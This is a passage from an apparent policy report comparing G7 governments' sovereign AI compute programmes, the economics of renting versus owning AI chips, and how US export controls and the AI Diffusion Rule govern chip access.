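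The Commission already scores cloud providers on 48 criteria in eight categories for its own purchasing, without waiting for the law (European Commission, *Sovereign Cloud Framework explained*, 2026). This scale is separate from the law's and has its own grades, so a provider could do well on one and still need a fresh assessment for the other.

### France, Germany and Italy

The largest plan in France is from SoftBank, the Japanese investment group. It has pledged to develop and operate 5 gigawatts of AI data centres there at a cost of up to €75 billion, according to *France hosts the G7 with an AI pitch* (Stanciuc, 2026). A first phase of about €45 billion would provide 3.1 gigawatts in Hauts-de-France, in the north. SoftBank announced the plan around the Choose France investment summit, where companies promised some €93 billion for 71 projects. The Canadian asset manager Brookfield is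 also increasing its spending on French data centres.

SoftBank's 5-gigawatt plan is several times larger than the whole gigafactory programme. Seven gigafactories of the minimum size would use about 1.4 gigawatts, even allowing two kilowatts per chip to cover cooling and other equipment. But SoftBank's €75 billion budget looks small for 5 gigawatts. At the gigafactories' price of €40,000–50,000 per chip, filling that capacity would cost at least €100 billion, so customers would probably have to supply some of the chips. Who those customers are would then matter as much as SoftBank's own plans.

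France lists €100 million for pioneering AI projects and a €24 million fund to guarantee bank loans in *Implementing the G7 AI Adoption Roadmap*, a collection of G7 members' own entries compiled by Canada's industry ministry, ISED. Neither is specifically for compute. The state mainly offers data-centre investors nuclear electricity and political backing.

Mistral's data centres are closer to what Macron means by independence. McNeil reports that the company runs a campus in the Paris area that is one of the largest AI data centres in the EU. Mistral uses the campus itself and rents capacity to other companies, but the chips come from Nvidia.

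Germany has the strongest public machine, JUPITER, at the Jülich research centre. It has about 24,000 Nvidia chips and cost around €500 million, which the EU, the federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia shared. The EuroHPC JU owns it, Jülich operates it, and researchers and companies apply for time on it. For paying customers, there is the industrial AI cloud in Munich, a project of about €1 billion that Deutsche Telekom and Nvidia announced in November 2025. It opened in early 2026 with nearly 10,000 Nvidia chips and is aimed at manufacturers. Deutsche Telekom operates it, and the German state owns more than a quarter of that company.

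Germany told the G7 that it had invested over €3.5 billion in AI since 2018, but this covers research, training and commercialisation as well as infrastructure, so its overall spending on infrastructure is hard to determine. The €3.5 billion figure averages less than €500 million a year, roughly the price of the JUPITER supercomputer.

Italy has done less. Its G7 entry includes €20 million a year for an industrial AI institute in Turin, eight centres that advise small firms, and a platform that offers computing help to African innovators, but no domestic compute programme. Italy's main public machine is Leonardo, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Bologna that the university consortium Cineca operates. It has about 14,000 older-generation Nvidia chips. The energy company Eni has a machine called HPC6, with a similar number of AMD chips, for its own industrial work. A gigafactory would greatly increase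 Italy's computing capacity. Italian sites featured in the informal call, but the winners are still unknown.

### Britain, Canada and Japan

Britain has concentrated its public money on the AI Research Resource, a group of supercomputers that academics, public bodies and small companies can use free of charge. The government has put over £1 billion into expanding it, according to the entries that ISED collected. The largest machine, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, opened in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips. That month, the government promised in its Compute Roadmap to make the resource 20 times larger by 2030.

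Twentyfold growth in five years means doubling about every 14 months, while the capacity that chipmakers add worldwide doubles every nine months. If both rates held, Britain's public machines would shrink as a share of the world's compute even if the country delivered everything in the roadmap. They would still give British researchers far more compute than they have now.

To attract private data centres, the UK government promises quicker planning decisions and better access to power in AI Growth Zones. It told the G7 that it had announced four zones, with £5 million of funding each. That is very little compared with the cost of a data centre, so the zones' success will depend on how much time they save developers. If delay costs British sites anything like what Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated for American ones, saving even a few months would be worth far more than the grant.

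The Sovereign AI Unit has up to £500 million to invest in British AI companies and help them obtain compute, so it may produce successful firms rather than buildings.

Nscale, a young British company, is the main private hope. It plans to supply Microsoft with roughly 200,000 chips at four sites across the United States and Europe, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Mulls Tiered AI Chip Export Rules* (2026). Only some of these will be in Britain. The companies announced in September 2025 that their site at Loughton, near London, would have about 23,000 Nvidia chips. Nscale would operate these chips, but Microsoft would decide who used them.

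Canada has announced some of its compute funding more than once. In its Sovereign AI Compute Strategy of December 2024, the government promised up to C$2 billion: C$700 million to help companies build data centres, C$1 billion for public supercomputers and C$300 million to help smaller firms pay for computing time. In Budget 2025, it announced C$925.6 million for domestic compute, public supercomputing and the use of AI in public services. Of this, C$800 million came from funds the government had already set aside, leaving C$125.6 million in new money.

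The 850 megawatts of sovereign capacity that Ottawa is negotiating with private partners would be a far bigger step. At SoftBank's French price of about €15 billion per gigawatt, it would cost nearly €13 billion, or around C$20 billion. Even if the entire C$925.6 million went into these projects, private partners would have to pay about 95 percent of the cost, and they would presumably want a say in who uses the capacity.

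Japan subsidises its own cloud companies. In 2024 the economy ministry agreed to pay Sakura Internet up to ¥50.1 billion towards Nvidia chips and the facilities to run them, with the company paying the rest. Sakura owns and operates the equipment and rents it to Japanese developers. In its 2025 budget, the government allocated ¥178 billion ($1.2 billion) to AI innovation, which includes research and training as well as computing resources.

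Rapidus, a company founded in 2022 to make advanced chips in Hokkaido, has received far more. By 2025 the government had committed about ¥1.7 trillion to it over several years, nearly ten times that annual AI allocation. Rapidus aims to begin mass production in 2027. If it succeeds, Japan will have a domestically owned company that can fabricate the most advanced processors, which among G7 members only the United States has now. Rapidus would still need customers with good chip designs, and high-bandwidth memory from another supplier. Japan is taking a bigger risk than Canada or Britain, but success at this point in the supply chain would give it much more leverage.

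### The United States as the measure of scale

The US government mainly helps private companies build faster. Its AI Action Plan and executive orders aim to speed up the building of data centres and their power supplies, and to export American AI technology to partner countries, according to the American entry in the G7 document. A July 2025 order offered faster federal permits to data centres that add more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand, and directed agencies to make federal land available. The Genesis Mission, a government programme, is building a platform for scientists to train models on federal research data.

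The companies supply most of the capital and decide who gets the capacity. The other governments are trying to catch up with an industry that needs permits and electricity from the state much more than subsidies.

| Programme | Money | Capacity | Owner or operator, and chips | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: supercomputers and AI factories | Joint EU and national funds | 12 supercomputers deployed; 19 AI factories being set up | EuroHPC JU and host centres; mainly Nvidia and AMD | Researchers, companies and public bodies, through access calls |
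| EU: gigafactories | €10 billion public offer, about €1 billion of it committed in July 2026; €20 billion private money sought | Up to seven sites planned, at least 100,000 chips each; none running | Winning consortia; letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm | Public and private users in participating states |
| France: SoftBank | Up to €75 billion, private | 5 gigawatts planned | SoftBank | Commercial customers |
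| France: Mistral | Mainly private | Paris-area campus running | Mistral; Nvidia | Mistral and its cloud customers |
| Germany: JUPITER | About €500 million, public | About 24,000 chips running | EuroHPC JU and Jülich; Nvidia | Researchers and companies, on application |
| Germany: industrial AI cloud | About €1 billion, private | Nearly 10,000 chips running | Deutsche Telekom; Nvidia | Paying companies |
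| Italy: Leonardo | EU and Italian public funds | About 14,000 older chips running | EuroHPC JU and Cineca; Nvidia | Researchers and companies, on application |
| UK: AI Research Resource | Over £1 billion, public | 5,448 chips running in Bristol, plus smaller machines; twentyfold growth planned by 2030 | Universities; mainly Nvidia | Academics, public bodies and small firms, free |
| UK: Nscale at Loughton | Private | About 23,000 chips planned | Nscale, for Microsoft; Nvidia | Microsoft and its customers |
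| Canada: sovereign compute | C$925.6 million in Budget 2025, of which C$125.6 million is new | 850 megawatts under negotiation | Private partners | Not yet settled |
| Japan: Sakura Internet | Up to ¥50.1 billion in subsidy | Cloud capacity running and expanding | Sakura Internet; Nvidia | Paying developers |
| Japan: Rapidus | About ¥1.7 trillion committed by 2025 | Mass production of chips planned for 2027 | Rapidus, which would make its customers' designs | Chip designers |
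| United States | Mostly private | 72 percent of world AI compute since 2022 | Hyperscalers and AI developers; Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD | The owners and their customers |

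## The case for renting compute, and whether national programmes pay

A government that spends a billion euros on a national AI data centre cannot spend that money on power lines, engineering courses or hospital software. Christoph (2026), in *What Sovereign AI Budgets Actually Buy*, suggests that finance ministries compare each project with the best other use of the same money. A government should build at home only if the bargaining power it gains is worth more than that alternative. Otherwise it should share capacity with its neighbours, or buy it on terms that let it exit. Many economists and policy institutes think this test would lead most states to rent most of their compute.

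### Why renting may be the better buy

The economic argument for renting compute starts from comparative advantage: a country gains by specialising in what it does relatively well and buying the rest, even if it could make everything itself. Garicano and Grimm (2026) support this argument with historical examples in *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe*. Mexico, Argentina and Brazil wasted much of the twentieth century trying to replace imports with domestic goods, while Singapore, Taiwan and South Korea grew rich by joining global manufacturing. But Taiwan's government also helped to found and finance TSMC, so the comparison is stronger evidence for importing technology early on than for never building any.

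The amount of money needed to compete strengthens the case for renting compute. Garicano and Grimm point out that Meta will spend $125 billion on chips in 2026, more than Germany spends on defence, and is still failing to catch up with the leading model developers. Europe has also tried to catch up with a US technology company before, when France and Germany set out in 2005 to build Quaero, a rival to Google. The partners fell out, Germany started its own version, and both projects had ended by 2013.

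Cloud companies face a milder version of the same problem. *Build AI, Don't Block Access* (Barczentewicz, 2026) uses rankings from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tests how well providers' clusters work. In April 2026, only three EU-headquartered companies, Nebius, Scaleway and Gcore, reached the top three tiers. Training a large language model on a third-tier cluster costs about 15 percent more in total than on a second-tier one at the same hourly price, because breakdowns and slow repairs waste time that the customer has paid for. For running a finished model, SemiAnalysis puts the difference below 1 percent. The quality gap therefore matters much more to a European laboratory that wants to train frontier models than to a bank that runs a small one.

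Barczentewicz wrote before the Commission published its proposed cloud law, and he argued mainly against a blanket preference for European providers, which France and 25 European cloud executives wanted. The proposal instead covers public purchasing and leaves private companies free to rent from anyone, so much of the harm he warned of would not occur.

If building compute is a poor use of money, adopting AI may be a better one. *The smart second mover* (Saa-Requejo, July 2025) compares Europe with nineteenth-century Germany and America, which had not invented Britain's industrial technology but were big enough to exploit it. It proposes that Europe leave model-building to others and help its carmakers, drug companies and machine builders use AI quickly. The essay recommends tax deductions for installing AI, shared pools of factory and health data, lighter regulation, and a requirement that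 developers offer standard interfaces so that customers can change models without expensive retraining.

Martens (2024) argues in *Catch-up with the US or prosper below the tech frontier?* that building applications on existing models takes far less compute and investment than building new models. Governments could use many more of these applications. According to Saa-Requejo in *The Smart Second Mover, Part II*, very little European public spending on defence, health, education and administration goes to AI.

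Advocates of renting disagree about who will make money from AI. Saa-Requejo thinks competition may turn models into a cheap commodity, so that the profits go to the companies that use them well. A policy brief from CSDS (2026), a Brussels research centre, also says value is moving from infrastructure to business applications. Garicano and Grimm think the best models are getting further ahead of the rest. They found the previous Anthropic model painful to use after trying its successor, Fable, and they put Mistral's revenue at less than 1 percent of Anthropic's. SemiAnalysis' estimates, which Barczentewicz cites, fit Garicano and Grimm's view better. By those estimates, Anthropic's annualised revenue almost quintupled within a few months, passing $44 billion by spring 2026, while its gross margin on running models rose from under 40 percent to over 70 percent.

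Either view can justify renting. If models become a commodity, a country has little reason to build its own, and if the leaders pull further ahead, it has little chance of catching them. But dependence is also more dangerous in the second case, because a country that lost access to the best models would have nothing nearly as good to use instead.

The gains from adoption are not guaranteed either. Bruegel's *Europe’s artificial intelligence strategy should be built on European strengths* (2026), a short paper from a Brussels economics institute, favours adoption over development but concedes that even the United States has not worked out how to turn AI use into higher productivity. An adoption subsidy could fail just as a data centre could, but it would usually lose less money, because a government can end a tax credit after two years but cannot return a data centre it has already built and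 equipped.

### Managed interdependence

Renting all its compute from one company would expose a government to that company's prices and outages. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends "managed interdependence", in which a state accepts that it will depend on others, spreads that dependence across several suppliers and partners, and makes sure it can move its work between them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) similarly defines sovereignty partly as the ability to make real choices while depending on others.

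Tanner and colleagues suggest that a government ask four questions about each layer of the supply chain. Would a disruption at that layer stall everything else? Could the government improve its position within three to five years? Are there real alternatives to the present supplier? If not, could contracts, a second source or better technical design reduce the risk?

For advanced chips, a country like Canada would probably answer yes to the first question, no to the second and hardly any to the third. Those answers suggest supply agreements and spare stock, since a chip factory would take too long to build. For electricity, it could answer yes to the second question, so public money would do more good there than in chips. Cloud services have several suppliers, and the difficulty is switching between them.

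Switching providers is easier with an open-weight model than with a closed one. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so a ministry can copy the model and its own data to another cloud and start again there. A ministry that uses a closed model sends its requests to the developer's servers. If it loses access, it has to adopt a different model, which may answer the same questions differently, and retest everything. James Landay of Stanford University says in Stanford HAI's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* that countries become locked in to American companies very easily and can find it very expensive to change.

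Christoph thinks contracts with several vendors can keep a customer free to switch at a fraction of the cost of building at home, but only if the customer has tested switching. He also recommends that governments negotiate training for their own engineers, because governments often become dependent after the sale, when only the supplier's staff can run the system. A third party can hold the source code in case the supplier withdraws.

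These precautions protect well against a supplier's bankruptcy or a sharp price rise, but much less against an order from the US government, which could bind every American supplier on the same day. Tanner and colleagues themselves note that contractual safeguards have limits under geopolitical stress. Open-weight models partly reduce this risk, but many of the strongest are Chinese. In the year to August 2025, Chinese models made up 17.1 percent of downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, against 15.8 percent for American ones. The Chinese government cannot switch off a model that a ministry has already downloaded, but the model's developers may have trained it to avoid subjects the government censors.

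In *RAND Europe's Response to the EU Cloud and AI Development Act*, Shamir and Negele (2025), like Kendall in Britain, would rather see the EU become indispensable in parts of the supply chain. Japan's experience with photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings that chip factories need, shows the limits of this approach. Christoph recounts that Japan restricted exports of photoresists and two other chemicals to South Korea in 2019. The controls cost no public money and caused real difficulty, but they also drove South Korea to find suppliers in Belgium, the United States and Taiwan. In 2024 a Japanese state fund bought the photoresist maker JSR for $6 billion. Christoph thinks the purchase added little, because Japan's export laws already let it control the company's sales.

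The institutes that recommend interdependence have interests of their own. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TSMC fund the Brookings Institution, which published Tanner and colleagues' report with the Brussels think tank CEPS. Most of them also fund CEPS. Both institutes say that donors do not influence their findings. Barczentewicz's employer, the International Center for Law & Economics, says it has received money from companies on both sides of such questions. These funding ties call for the same caution as Nvidia's enthusiasm for sovereignty, though readers can check the cost arithmetic without trusting either side.

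### What an hour of computing costs

A simple formula gives the cost of each hour of useful work from one chip:

cost per chip-hour = capital cost ÷ (lifetime hours × share of hours used) + power draw × electricity price.

The European Commission's estimate for a gigafactory of 100,000 chips implies a cost of about €45,000 ($51,000) per installed chip, including its share of the building and cooling. Five years contain 43,800 hours. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026) reports that an Nvidia server with eight H100 chips draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, and that a large modern data centre uses another 14 percent for cooling and other overheads. That is up to 1.45 kilowatts per chip.

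Electricity prices are the least certain input. Saa-Requejo puts European energy costs at two to three times the American level. The table uses an assumed price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour in the United States, roughly what industry there pays, twice that in France, which has a large nuclear fleet, and three times that in Germany. Capital cost is the same in all three countries because chips account for most of it and sell on a world market.

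| | United States | France | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed electricity price per kilowatt-hour | 8 cents | 16 cents | 24 cents |
| Power cost per chip-hour | $0.12 | $0.23 | $0.35 |
| Total cost at 90 percent use | $1.41 | $1.53 | $1.64 |
| Total cost at 60 percent use | $2.06 | $2.17 | $2.29 |
| Total cost at 20 percent use | $5.94 | $6.05 | $6.17 |

Even at triple the electricity price, a German cluster costs only 23 cents more than an equally busy American one for each hour a chip is in use. At 90 percent use, the gap is about 16 percent, within the 12–20 percent range that Lokshin found across 85 countries. Idle chips raise the cost far more, since a fall in use from 90 to 60 percent adds 65 cents to this hourly cost in all three countries. An American cluster at 76 percent use therefore costs as much per hour of use as a German one at 90 percent. Newer chips need more electricity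 than the H100, but at 2 kilowatts each the gap between Germany and the United States would be only 32 cents.

The useful life of the chips matters about as much. If they earned money for only three years, capital cost at 90 percent use would rise from $1.29 to $2.16 an hour. Critics of national programmes often warn of this. The German foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung says that Nvidia's rapid release of new hardware undermines the finances of "neoclouds", the young companies that rent out AI chips.

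Recent prices only partly support them. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracks the advertised prices of 17 chip models at 75 providers. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median on-demand price of the oldest group of chips fell from $1.77 to $1.06 an hour. The median rose from $1.35 to $1.60 for chips released between 2020 and 2023, including the H100, and from $2.12 to $5.45 for the newest group. The listings vary from month to month, so part of these changes may reflect a different mix of chips. Still, the rental value of H100s has risen during a shortage rather than collapsed, though it could fall again when supply catches up.

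On cost alone, the case for renting was clearly stronger in 2024 than it is now. At a rental price of $5.45 an hour, a German owner would pay less than a renter if the chips were busy more than 23 percent of the time. At the October 2024 price of $2.12, they would have had to be busy 66 percent of the time. The real thresholds are higher, because the formula leaves out staff, repairs and interest, and borrowing at 8 percent would add about a quarter to the capital cost. Customers who sign long contracts also pay less than the on-demand price, which raises the thresholds further.

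A company can also pay a developer for each request instead of renting chips. HTEC's *Sovereign AI Economics*, a vendor's white paper, compares that option with owning a $1 million system, which pays for itself in under a year at 60 percent use and in nearly three years at 20 percent. HTEC finds that how heavily the system is used matters more than the choice of hardware or the electricity price.

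### What national programmes can show for the money

Public clusters need customers, and current plans look weakest on this point. According to Open Future, the EU will buy computing time worth up to 17 percent of the cost of a gigafactory's computing equipment, and participating states must pay at least as much. If each side pays 17 percent, public orders will cover about a third of that cost. The consortium must sell the rest of the capacity, and the tender lets it sign up hyperscalers as anchor customers. The Commission expects Amazon, Microsoft and Google to account for about 65 percent of demand for European data centres by 2028.

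According to the think tank interface, a gigafactory operator can either sign one or a few very large customers, as in the United States and China, or serve many customers with small and medium workloads. Large customers would keep the chips busy, but those big enough are mostly the American companies on which Europe wants to depend less. Serving smaller European customers would fit that aim better, but there may be too few of them. Internet Policy Review's *The AI Gigafactory* adds that contracts and investment funds seem poorly suited to steering who uses the machines. Many of Europe's largest neoclouds already depend on work that the hyperscalers cannot fit into their own data centres, according to Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung.

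No gigafactory is running yet, so there are no use rates to test these worries. Use rates for existing public machines would help, but they are scarce. They would also be hard to interpret, because researchers and start-ups use these machines for free, and a free machine can be full of work that nobody would have paid for.

In *Datacenter Delusions*, Leicht thinks the problem starts earlier, because governments have not decided what their chips are for. A state might want to run a few sensitive services at home, run all its AI at home, train specialised models or train frontier models. Each aim needs different chips, buildings and levels of security. He found in 2025 that most countries with ambitious plans, other than the United States and China, wanted the equivalent of 100,000 to 500,000 H100s but had not chosen any of these aims. That would be far more than a few sensitive services need,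 but far too little to compete with the hyperscalers. He also expected such projects to struggle commercially, partly because rental prices had been low and unstable, though the shortage has weakened that point for now.

Garicano and Grimm interviewed European data centre operators over two months, and all said Europe would not build at scale without subsidies. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the essay does not say how many they interviewed, and companies that might receive a subsidy have a reason to call it necessary.

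Data centres create few jobs for the money they cost. The French government expects more than 15,600 jobs from the €93 billion that companies pledged at this year's Choose France summit, according to Stanciuc. That is about €6 million per job. Not all 71 projects are data centres, which need few staff once running, so the cost per job for data centres alone is probably higher. Syed and colleagues report that outside the G7, a $300 million American public investment in Africa Data Centres created 31.3 megawatts of capacity and roughly 100 direct jobs, or about three per megawatt. At that rate, Canada's planned 850 megawatts of sovereign capacity would employ around 2,700 people. Very large sites probably need fewer people per megawatt, but construction would add temporary jobs.

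Tax revenue is harder to estimate because it depends on each deal. Christoph warns that countries competing for the same projects with cheap electricity and tax holidays hand most of the gain to the investor. Power, water and land with permits are scarce, so a state that can offer them could ask for more in return, such as computing time for its universities.

The research benefits are real but hard to price. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre used more than 10 million chip-hours on public machines to train Apertus, an open model released in September 2025. At the March 2026 H100 contract price of $2.35 an hour, that time would have cost about $24 million. Christoph argues that a similar sum spent on commercial access to stronger models would have bought more raw capability, but that Apertus gave Switzerland more independence and gave everyone a model to build on.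 He would count Apertus as spending on research or standards. Much of what Britain and the EU spend on free supercomputing time belongs in the same category, and governments could defend it as they defend spending on telescopes or particle accelerators.

### Power, grids and emissions

Electricity adds little to the cost of a chip-hour, but it largely determines where developers can build, because waiting for a grid connection can cost them more than expensive power does. European data centres delivered in 2022–25 are on average 46 kilometres from the nearest major city, but the average rises to 175 kilometres for those that developers plan to deliver in 2026–28, according to Social Europe's *Europe’s AI Revolution Runs on Public Infrastructure*. Developers are looking for cheaper power and land and faster grid connections.

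Renting compute from the United States moves electricity demand there, where supply is also under strain. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (Cruzes, 2026) cites an estimate that American data centres used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, or 4.4 percent of the country's electricity, with 325 to 580 terawatt-hours projected for 2028. If American grids cannot keep up, foreign customers may find less capacity to rent or pay more for it.

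Emissions depend mainly on the grid that supplies the chips. Syed and colleagues modelled a cluster of 1,024 H100s running at full power all year in a fairly inefficient building. It would emit 412 tons of carbon dioxide a year on Sweden's hydroelectric and nuclear power, 1,647 tons on Oregon's hydroelectric power, and about 6,500 tons on a grid with the average carbon intensity they give for high-income countries. They used national averages rather than measurements from real sites, so the figures are more useful for comparing countries than for planning a particular building.

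The cooling method makes a similar difference to water use. In the same study's model of the United Arab Emirates, evaporative cooling would use 34.3 million litres a year, and immersing the chips in liquid would use under 0.6 million. G7 countries are mostly cooler and wetter, but dry parts of Italy or California would face much the same choice.

On the emissions figures, Germany would do better to rent compute from a country with a cleaner grid than to build its own. A German hospital could rent chips in Sweden or France, where EU law applies and most power is generated without fossil fuels, so it would not have to use an American company or a data centre in the United States. Much of the saving that economists attribute to trade is available within Europe, though the chips would still come from Nvidia.

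### What the rental price leaves out

Renting works only when capacity is available, and in early 2026 it often was not. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes a rush for chips as demand for Anthropic's Claude models and for open models soared. By April, on-demand capacity had sold out, and customers had booked everything due to come online before August or September. The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract had risen from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour in five months. Large AI companies often sign for 50 to 100 megawatts at a time, for four or five years, which leaves smaller European customers to take whatever capacity remains.

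Barczentewicz presents these facts as a reason not to shut out foreign suppliers, but they are equally a reason to be wary of relying on hourly rental. Building new clusters would not have solved the problem quickly, because they need the same scarce parts. SemiAnalysis expects AI to take 86 percent of the output of TSMC's most advanced mass-production process in 2027, up from about 60 percent in 2026, and new factory space takes years to build. Governments that already owned chips in March 2026 had some protection, but any that started a project that month had to wait for parts along with other buyers.

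A long rental contract is the obvious remedy, but it makes renting much more like owning. A customer that reserves capacity for five years usually pays for it whether or not the chips are in use, so it carries the same risk of idle hours that makes public clusters expensive. The customer avoids the trouble of building, but someone else still controls the chips. Governments can reduce the risk by combining their orders. Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a Tony Blair Institute paper, that suppliers will give priority to countries that show strong, coordinated demand.

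Supporters of national programmes also expect compute to attract other industries. Doan, Levy and Storchan (2025), in *Financing Infrastructure for a Competitive European AI*, compare AI with electricity and the internet, and warn that Europe will become dependent without massive, coordinated investment. The European Commission says that steady orders from gigafactories will stimulate European chip design. Neither forecast is backed by a measured effect on local firms. The gigafactory tender only encourages bidders to use European-designed hardware, and the Commission's letters of intent are with three American chip companies. CEPS (2025) accepts that Europe needs more compute but calls it "no magic pill" for competitiveness. Local demand for specialised chips could help a young European chip-design firm, but the gigafactories as planned do little to guarantee that demand.

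Most seriously, the rental price leaves out the risk of losing access, which CEPS's *The EU's sovereign AI plans* considers alongside the risk of falling behind. Leicht adds that nobody can store AI output like oil or gas, so an interruption would have immediate effects. Garicano and Grimm answer that heavy use protects the customer, because American companies would lobby against losing European sales, much as Nvidia lobbies to sell chips to China. That is plausible for trade disputes but less reassuring in a security crisis, when a government may act before anyone has time to lobby.

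A domestic compute reserve works like insurance, so its price matters. At $51,000 per chip over five years, a reserve of 1,000 chips would cost about $10 million a year before power and staff. A large health service could reasonably pay that to keep its most important systems running. A reserve of 100,000 chips would cost about $1 billion a year, and most of that capacity would protect work that could wait. Some leading advocates of renting accept a small reserve. Bruegel would limit public investment in compute to what keeps the economy viable during a disruption, and Song and colleagues want a domestic minimum for areas such as health care and national security.

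For most G7 states, the evidence supports combining a small state-controlled reserve, long contracts with several suppliers for predictable needs, and ordinary renting for the rest. It does not support building very large public clusters in the hope that customers will appear. Germany's industrial cloud in Munich is easier to justify because it is modest in size and aimed at paying manufacturers. The balance would shift towards ownership if rental prices stayed near their present level for several years and public operators could show that their chips were well used. Faster permits and grid connections are worth paying for under either policy, because state-owned clusters and foreign companies' data centres wait in the same queue for power.

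## The American case for conditional access, and how chips are allocated

American law covers AI chips whether a G7 state buys or rents them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, decides which chips need a licence, where they may go and who may use them. Between January 2025 and November 2026, BIS published a worldwide licensing system, declined to enforce it, drafted a replacement, withdrew the draft and then issued a narrower rule. Throughout that period, a British or French company could buy American AI chips for use at home without a licence, though the withdrawn draft would have ended this.

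### Why Washington attaches conditions

The American case for conditional access starts with the harm an enemy could do with a frontier model. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Biden administration's chip rule, warned that such models could help people without expert training make chemical or biological weapons, and could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. Training these models takes large clusters of chips, so a government that controls where the clusters go largely controls who can train one. A finished model is harder to contain, because a thief can immediately copy it anywhere in the world.

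BIS judged that controlled chips sold to an ally could still be stolen or diverted (passed to a buyer not allowed to have them), even if that country had strong export controls. Chinese companies had already used foreign subsidiaries to buy chips in countries where no licence was necessary.

Refusing to sell would hurt the United States too. Foreign companies may find uses for AI that American ones would miss, and American developers may need to build large clusters abroad. The Trump administration has kept this half of the argument. The Bureau of Industry and Security promised in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) to promote "the global adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes" while protecting national security. (Following an executive order, American official documents now use "super intelligence" instead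 of "artificial intelligence".) An ally that builds on American chips and software helps pay for the next generation of both and has less reason to buy from Huawei.

Washington hopes to achieve both aims by attaching conditions to chip access. Because it can withhold the chips, it can ask a foreign data centre for guards, customer checks and inspections that it would otherwise struggle to impose. The ally gets chips in return for giving the United States some assurance about where they end up. The case for a condition is weaker when it has nothing to do with security, as the dispute over the March 2026 draft showed.

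### How American law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

An Nvidia GPU for a data centre near Paris may travel from TSMC's factory in Taiwan to an assembler elsewhere in Asia and then to France without entering the United States. It is still subject to US export controls under the foreign direct product rule, which covers an item made abroad if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States with American software, and TSMC's factories use American machines, so the rule covers practically every advanced AI chip.

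The rule binds foreign manufacturers directly. After BIS added two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries to its Entity List, a blacklist, factories making chips for these companies needed an American licence before delivering them, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

The rule for AI chips depends on both the type of chip and its destination. Before 2025, the destinations were groups of countries that concerned the US government. The Diffusion Rule replaced those groups with the word "worldwide", and the November 2026 rule kept that change, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. So American law covers an AI chip shipped to Lyon, although BIS does not currently require a licence. To require one, BIS would only have to change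 its list of licence requirements.

The controls still apply after a chip is delivered. Sending it on to another country is a "reexport", and passing it to another user in the same country is a "transfer". A French cloud company that sold its used GPUs to another firm in France would be making a transfer under American law. The controls would probably also cover a European-designed chip if it was powerful enough and was made with American tools. Buying from European designers would therefore do less for the gigafactories' independence than it might seem.

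BIS measures a chip's power by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation.

A chip can do more operations per second on short numbers than on long ones, and multiplying by the bit length makes the results comparable. BIS uses whichever format gives the highest total. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. That is consistent with an American tariff that, according to the law firm Pillsbury, has two bands, one of which covers chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500. The White House's examples of covered chips include the H200, which has the same processor as the H100 but more memory. The main controls on data-centre chips start at a TPP of 4,800, less than a third of the H100's.

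Newer chips have a much higher total processing performance (TPP) than the H100. A GPU from Nvidia's GB300 generation performs about 15,000 trillion four-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 60,000. A limit set in TPP therefore allows about a quarter as many GB300s as H100s.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration published its framework in January 2025, a week before leaving office. It required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, but eased the requirement for countries the administration trusted. It also covered the weights, or learned numbers, of the most advanced closed models. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) gives the threshold as more than 10^26 training operations. A site with 200,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their top speed could reach that threshold in about two weeks.

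The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 other places, including all the other G7 states. BIS chose countries that had measures against diversion and whose companies were likely to use AI in the allies' common interest. Only 10 of the EU's 27 members were on the list. Poland, Portugal, Austria and Greece were among those left out.

A company from a listed country needed no licence to receive chips at home or in another listed country. It had to sign a one-time certificate promising not to pass the chips to banned users or to companies from outside the list. It also could not rent those companies enough computing power to train a model above the threshold. The seller had to send the certificate to BIS when a buyer's total reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s.

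China and the other countries under an American arms embargo were at the bottom, along with Macau, and BIS would normally refuse licences for exports to them. Most other countries were in between, and the rule gave each a quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. BIS could double the quota if the country's government promised to protect the chips to American standards. Applicants had to show a firm purchase order, which made it harder to reserve part of a quota without intending to use it. Small orders did not need a licence.

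A company could buy chips outside its country's quota by becoming a validated end user, a buyer that BIS approves in advance. Once it passed an intensive review and accepted security rules, it had its own allowance in each country. The allowances grew every quarter until 2027, but BIS set them so that the largest permitted cluster would be about a year behind what frontier training required.

| Limit for countries in the middle tier | TPP | In H100s | In GB300s |
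|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 450 |
| Country quota, 2025–27 | 790 million | 50,000 | 13,000 |
| Country quota with government assurances | 1.58 billion | 100,000 | 26,000 |
| One approved company in one country, end of 2026 | 4.27 billion | 270,000 | 71,000 |
| One approved company in one country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 | 84,000 |

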